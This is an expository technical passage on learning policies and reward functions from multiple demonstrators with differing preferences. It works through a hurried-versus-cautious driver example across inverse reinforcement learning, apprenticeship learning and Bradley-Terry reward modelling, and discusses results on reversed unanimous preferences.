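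Suppose the data contain 200 samples of the hurried driver going fast past the school and 100 of the cautious driver going slowly. If π* is to go fast, the hurried driver has an expertise of 1 and the model predicts all her actions with certainty. It can give the cautious driver's actions a probability of at most one half, by setting her expertise to 0. If π* is to go slowly, the roles are reversed, and the model fits the data worse because it gives a probability of one half to 200 actions instead of 100. So when the model can set expertise freely in this state, it treats going fast as optimal and the cautious driver as someone who picks her speed at random, even though she drove slowly every time.

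Which driver counts as skilled here depends only on who supplied more samples. If the same driver supplied more everywhere, the learned policy copies her and is Pareto-optimal, but only because the method has discarded the other driver's preference. If different drivers supplied more in different places, the policy may be the good compromise or its opposite, driving fast only past the school.

The same choice is easier to see in a newer method. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) model every demonstrator's data as a mixture of one optimal and one suboptimal policy. Demonstrator i's expertise, αᵢ, is the optimal policy's share of that mixture. They train a classifier to recognise who produced each recorded action, convert its output into a score for optimality, and update the expertise estimates until the scores and estimates are consistent. The suboptimal policy no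 longer has to be random, so the method can recognise consistent bad habits. In tests with expertise levels between 0.1 and 0.9, the first stage classified more than 99.9% of the samples correctly. The demonstrators in those tests mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it, so one of the two policies really was better.

Such a model can fit the hurried and cautious drivers' data perfectly by giving one driver an expertise of 1 and the other an expertise of 0, but the data don't determine which driver gets which. Pan and colleagues recognise that the levels can come out inverted, so they ask an expert to check five samples, or even just one. This easily corrects the error when demonstrators differ in skill, but if they differ in values, the expert's answer decides whose values count as correct. The method also restarts if the estimated levels are almost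 equal, treating this as a failure to tell the demonstrators apart, although almost equal levels would be correct for two equally skilled people who want different things.

Simple quality filters have a similar bias. *CuraEval* (2026) describes one project that sorts T-shirt-folding demonstrations into quality tiers by duration, and another that uses measures of jerkiness. Sorting by duration would rank the cautious driver's trips worst. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) lists smoothness as a proxy for operator skill, along with methods that flag unusual demonstrations. If most drivers are in a hurry, those methods would tend to flag the cautious ones. Filtering may not even help with differences in skill. On robomimic's mixed-skill data, *CuraEval* found no filtered dataset with a statistically reliable advantage over the full one.

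The same problem arises in labelling data for machine learning. *NUTMEG* (2025) notes that models of annotators' competence treat consensus as correct and disagreement as error, so they may lose the valid judgements of minority groups. It instead estimates a separate correct answer for each group and accounts for these differences when judging annotators' reliability. In imitation learning, this would mean estimating one optimal policy per set of priorities and measuring skill only among people who share them. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) moves in this direction for unlabelled trajectories. Its mixture model combines each possible reward function, which represents what a person wants, with each possible temperature, which represents how randomly she acts. A driver who wants safety but drives erratically then differs in both reward and temperature from one who wants speed and drives consistently. The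 paper proves that trajectories of a certain finite length are enough to identify the mixture's parameters, apart from the names of the groups.

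## Inferring rewards from pooled demonstrations

Cloning copies experts' actions without modelling their objectives. Inverse reinforcement learning, as defined in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), finds the reward function that best explains an agent's observed behaviour. A standard learning algorithm can then search for the policy that earns the most reward, even if nobody demonstrated it. A reward function also tends to transfer to a changed environment better than a policy does. For example, if a new road opened, someone who knew how a driver valued time and risk could work out whether she should take it.

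Even a single expert's behaviour fits many reward functions. Each driver's speed, for example, fits a range of values for a unit of risk. A reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Only zero weights make both drivers optimal, because no single value for a unit of risk fits both speeds. An algorithm that infers one reward from their pooled data therefore cannot recover a reward that both drivers were pursuing.

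### Matching the pooled average

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an early method that avoids the ambiguity. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. If each feature is treated as an objective, a policy's feature expectations are its return vector. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations has the same return as the expert's policy under any weights, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify the expert's weights.

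When the demonstrations come from several experts, feature matching targets their average return vector, Σⱼ αⱼ J(πⱼ), which is exactly what the pooled clone earns. If that vector is dominated, a policy that matches it perfectly is dominated too. Zahavy and colleagues, in their work on the Frank-Wolfe method, describe feature matching as projecting the target onto the polytope of achievable feature expectations. The pooled average is already in the polytope, so the projection does not change it.

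The simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows how this happens. It starts from any policy and chooses a reward that favours moving from that policy's returns towards the target. It then finds the best policy for this reward, mixes it with the current policy to get as close to the target as possible, and repeats. For an equal pool of the two drivers' demonstrations, the target is 5.5 minutes saved and 5.5 units of risk. The cautious driver's policy saves less time and takes less risk than the target, so if the algorithm starts there, its first reward favours more of both. The hurried driver's policy is the best one for that reward, and an even mixture of the two policies hits the target.

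Suppose the algorithm starts instead from driving fast only past the school, which saves 1 minute and adds 10 units of risk. The first guess now gives equal weight to saved minutes and avoided risk, and the best policy under that guess is to drive fast only on the motorway. This policy beats the target on both objectives. But the algorithm then mixes it half and half with the bad starting policy, because it is designed to match the average.

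Abbeel and Ng also let a designer inspect the policies the algorithm finds as it runs and pick one by hand. The designer would see the good compromise in the second run, but only the two experts' policies in the first.

### Fitting one reward to both drivers

Another approach treats experts as imperfect and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the probability of a path in a deterministic environment as proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and paths with higher rewards are more likely.

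In the driving example, a trip's reward is the sum of what the driver earns on the motorway and past the school, so her choice of speed in each place follows a logistic function:

P(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ · minutes saved − w₂ · risk added))).

The exponent contains 10w₁ − w₂ on the motorway and w₁ − 10w₂ past the school. If the hurried driver supplies a share p of the trips, driving in the pool is fast with probability p in both places, and the best fit sets both expressions equal to log(p/(1−p)).

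An equal pool makes both expressions zero, so both weights are zero, which would mean that the drivers care about neither time nor risk. With a 60/40 pool, both expressions equal log 1.5, or about 0.405, so w₁ is about 0.037 and w₂ about −0.037. Since the formula subtracts w₂ times the risk, a negative w₂ means that the inferred reward rises with risk, as if the driver liked danger.

| Pool | Fast on the motorway | Fast past the school | w₁ (minutes) | w₂ (risk) | Best policy for the fitted reward |
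|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried 50%, cautious 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Hurried 60%, cautious 40% | 60% | 60% | 0.037 | −0.037 | Fast in both places |
| Hurried 40%, cautious 60% | 40% | 40% | −0.037 | 0.037 | Slow in both places |
| One third each, with the driver who slows only for the school | 67% | 33% | 0.077 | 0.077 | Fast on the motorway only |

The car's behavior depends on how an engineer uses the 60/40 fit. Ziebart and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood model matches the average features of the data. A car that samples its trips from this model therefore saves 6.6 minutes and takes on 6.6 units of risk on average, just as the pooled clone does. The model even gives the same probability, 24%, to driving fast only on the motorway and to driving fast only past the school.

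If the car instead maximises the fitted reward, it drives fast everywhere. This policy is Pareto-optimal, so inferring a reward has avoided a dominated policy, but only by adopting the majority's policy and ignoring the cautious driver. The reward also wrongly implies that the hurried driver enjoys danger, and that the cautious driver, who never drove fast, likes danger but often fails to act on it. Forbidding negative weights gives a more plausible reward, with weights of about 0.044 on minutes and zero on risk, but the best policy is still to drive fast in both places.

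In the last row of the table, the pool includes a driver who already makes the compromise, so most trips are fast on the motorway and most are slow past the school. The fitted reward then has sensible signs, and maximising it gives the compromise, whereas the pooled clone of the same three drivers is dominated. In these small examples, the fit is flexible enough for the optimised policy to take the majority's action in each place, so it finds a compromise only if those actions happen to make a compromise together.

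Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward to over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They call this reward the drivers' "collective utility function" and based it on 22 features, such as road type and turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route taken, compared with 72.4% for a model based on travel time alone. The drivers had similar jobs and may have had similar priorities. But predicting routes well doesn't show that the reward is a good one to optimise, since a pooled model can accurately predict the behaviour of a divided group without describing any of its members.

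Zahavy and colleagues point out a more general limit in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. No fixed reward on states and actions can single out a policy that has to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for that reward. An algorithm that infers a reward and also reproduces the pool's mixture of actions must get the randomness from somewhere else, such as the logistic model or a mixture of policies.

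### Beating the average instead of matching it

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that feature matching keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly. Their method instead treats the demonstrations as a baseline to beat. It assumes that the engineer knows the objectives and which direction improves each one, but not their relative weights.

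Let J̄ be the average return vector in the recordings, with risk counted as negative. The method solves

v* = max_π min_w [ w·J(π) − w·J̄ ],

where the weights in w are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst. The opponent puts all the weight on the objective where the policy has the smallest advantage over the baseline. The learner therefore seeks the policy with the largest advantage on every objective at once, and v* is the gap that measured the pooled clone's loss earlier. Whatever non-negative weights a person has, scaled to sum to 1, she scores the resulting policy at least v* above the pooled average.

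The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It compares this policy's returns with the baseline's, moves weight towards the objectives where the advantage is smallest, and repeats. After the last round, each run uses one policy drawn at random from those the algorithm found. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives.

When the two drivers contribute equally to the pool, equal weights produce a policy in the first round that drives fast on the motorway and slowly past the school. This policy beats the pooled average by 4.5 on both objectives, so the weights don't change and later rounds return the same policy.

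The method removes the domination, but its trade-off between time and risk isn't neutral. With a 60/40 pool, the baseline is 6.6 minutes and 6.6 units of risk, and the policy with the largest margin, 3.6 on both, also drives fast past the school on 20% of trips. The majority still shifts the policy towards speed, and so does the choice of units. If someone recorded risk in tenths of a unit, the equal pool would produce a car that speeds past the school on 40% of trips, because an advantage of 45 tenths on risk would count as ten times as large as one of 4.5 minutes.

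The assumption about directions is essential. An engineer who isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but then any gain on one is a loss on the other. Syed and Schapire note that including the negatives of all the features forces v* to zero, so the algorithm goes back to mimicking the baseline.

It also has to evaluate policies that nobody demonstrated, which requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate those responses from the recordings, treating any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end. That would be enough for the motorway and the school street, where the drivers recorded both speeds in both places, but it could not find the commuters' ring road, because neither commuter ever used it.

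Syed and Schapire tested the game-theoretic method on single experts in a simple three-lane driving simulator, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove at top speed, was indifferent to collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. Feature matching copied both the speed and the collisions. The game-theoretic method kept the top speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second, improving on the objective the expert had ignored. With no expert, it drove at medium speed without collisions.

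### A separate reward for each expert

If each demonstration is labeled with the expert who gave it, an algorithm can infer one reward per expert and decide later how to trade them off. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first infers a reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It then trains a policy on a weighted sum of these rewards and learns the weights by asking someone which of two runs of the policy is better. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it after each answer and picks pairs of runs for which the answer should rule out as many weights as possible.

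Peschl and colleagues say that this stage requires a single expert, whose answers to these questions determine which Pareto-optimal policy the system should aim for. The demonstrators' rewards limit what this expert can choose. In one test, two simulated experts had different goals but both avoided breaking vases, and the answers always favoured the run with more broken vases. The trained policy still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no weighted sum of the two rewards favoured breaking them.

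Without such a person, an engineer might add the experts' rewards together, but the result depends on their scales. Suppose the algorithm correctly infers that avoiding a unit of risk is worth 0.05 minutes to the hurried driver and 20 minutes to the cautious one. In the summed reward, it is worth the average, 10.025 minutes. Driving fast on the motorway stops being worthwhile at 10 minutes, just below that average, so the car drives slowly everywhere. If the engineer first rescales each reward so that a driver's own policy scores 1 and the other driver's scores 0, the compromise scores 0.95 for each driver and has by far the highest total.

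The ambiguity of inferred rewards causes a similar problem. The cautious driver's behaviour shows only that she values a unit of risk at more than 10 minutes. If the algorithm had inferred 12 minutes instead of 20, adding the unscaled rewards would have produced the compromise. A person who compares actual runs can correct for this arbitrary choice because she judges the car's behaviour rather than the inferred rewards.

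Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with a method that learns one reward entirely from pairwise comparisons. In a small simulated emergency, an agent had to lead six people to safety and spend the remaining time at a fire extinguisher. With 25 comparisons, the agent trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the extinguisher. The agent trained with the single-reward method used 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there. MORAL had a large advantage because it also received demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire. A program following a fixed rule answered all the comparisons. When Peschl and colleagues made 10% of the answers random in another test, the policies matched the intended trade-off much less closely.

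MORAL treats each expert's reward as a separate objective. In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead infer a vector of rewards for each expert and penalise differences between the vectors to encourage "reward consensus". For the two drivers, the vectors would agree on how much time and risk each trip involves, and the drivers would differ only in how much weight they give to each. The shared vector lets the method serve preferences that no expert demonstrated. Yang and colleagues also train a network to predict the preferences behind unlabelled recordings, and report that the method approaches expert-level performance when every recording has a label. Someone must still specify which preference the final policy should serve.

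### Asking people to compare results

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use the Bradley-Terry model, which *STAGE* applied to comparisons of driving style, to train a reward model that gives each response a number. They train the language model further to produce responses with high rewards. Developers normally fit one reward model to everybody's choices.

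Asking experts to compare options can reveal agreement that doesn't appear in their demonstrations. If both drivers compare all four kinds of trip, they agree about only one pair. Both prefer driving fast only on the motorway to driving fast only past the school. Neither driver makes either kind of trip, so their recordings don't show this agreement.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that the fitted rewards rank options by Borda count if the model can give each option any reward. Under this voting rule, an option gets one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it.

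| Trip | Points from the hurried driver | Points from the cautious driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on the motorway only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast in both places | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Slow in both places | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast past the school only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The compromise ranks first unless one driver supplies more than two thirds of the comparisons. Even a reward that is only a weighted sum of minutes and risk ranks it first. When fitted to the same comparisons, with equal numbers from each driver, this reward gives saved minutes and avoided risk a weight of about 0.059 each, whereas fitting it to the demonstrations gave both a weight of zero.

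If people want entirely different things, one reward may still satisfy nobody. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen robot with two users, one who wanted it to open the microwave and one who wanted it to move the kettle. A single reward model predicted the users' choices correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the robot trained with it did what the user wanted in 27% of runs. The paper's alternative learns a few directions along which preferences vary, then estimates a new user's weights on those directions from her answers to some comparisons. This raised success to 83% when the training data showed who made each comparison, but only to 33% when it didn't.

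If everyone prefers one response to another, a Borda ranking always places it higher. But real reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so they compute rewards from features of the text and can't give each response an arbitrary reward. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with Bradley-Terry or any similar convex loss can reverse a unanimous preference.

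Their counterexample has two features, which could be length and accuracy. One group values both equally, while a smaller group wants only brevity. Three responses have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in the reverse order. The best-fitting reward function spaces the three rewards evenly, which it can do by rewarding length and ignoring accuracy. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each response. The copy of the third is slightly shorter and more accurate than the original, and both groups prefer it. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on length, so it ranks the copy below the original.

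Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the error to a limit on the size of the reward weights. When people disagree about a pair of responses, a large difference in reward raises the loss because it strongly contradicts some of them. These disagreements keep the weights small, and minimizing the loss then favors fitting common comparisons and responses that differ a lot. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses has almost no influence.

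Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reversal can still occur with more flexible rewards, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. Changing the data can help. They prove that linear rewards respect every unanimous preference in an idealised setting where the compared responses differ by equal amounts, in directions spread evenly over all the features. Even then, linear rewards may go against a majority.

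If the inferred reward reverses a unanimous preference between two responses, a system that maximises it may choose a response that everyone likes less than an available alternative. That choice is Pareto-dominated, with people in place of objectives. The error comes from fitting many people's preferences with a restricted formula, whereas the pooled clone's error comes from copying each expert part of the time.

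*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured how often this happens with real people. Five people each ranked four statements written by a language model, and each trial drew 500 questions. A linear Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these rankings reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

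Nasipuri and colleagues' alternative requires the reward to order the unanimous pairs correctly, and as many majority pairs as possible without contradiction. To make this possible, it adds a separate correction to each statement's reward and keeps the corrections small. It also penalises pairs that the linear formula misorders without them, because a correction for one statement does not help score new statements. Without the corrections, the resulting linear reward reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the majority pairs.
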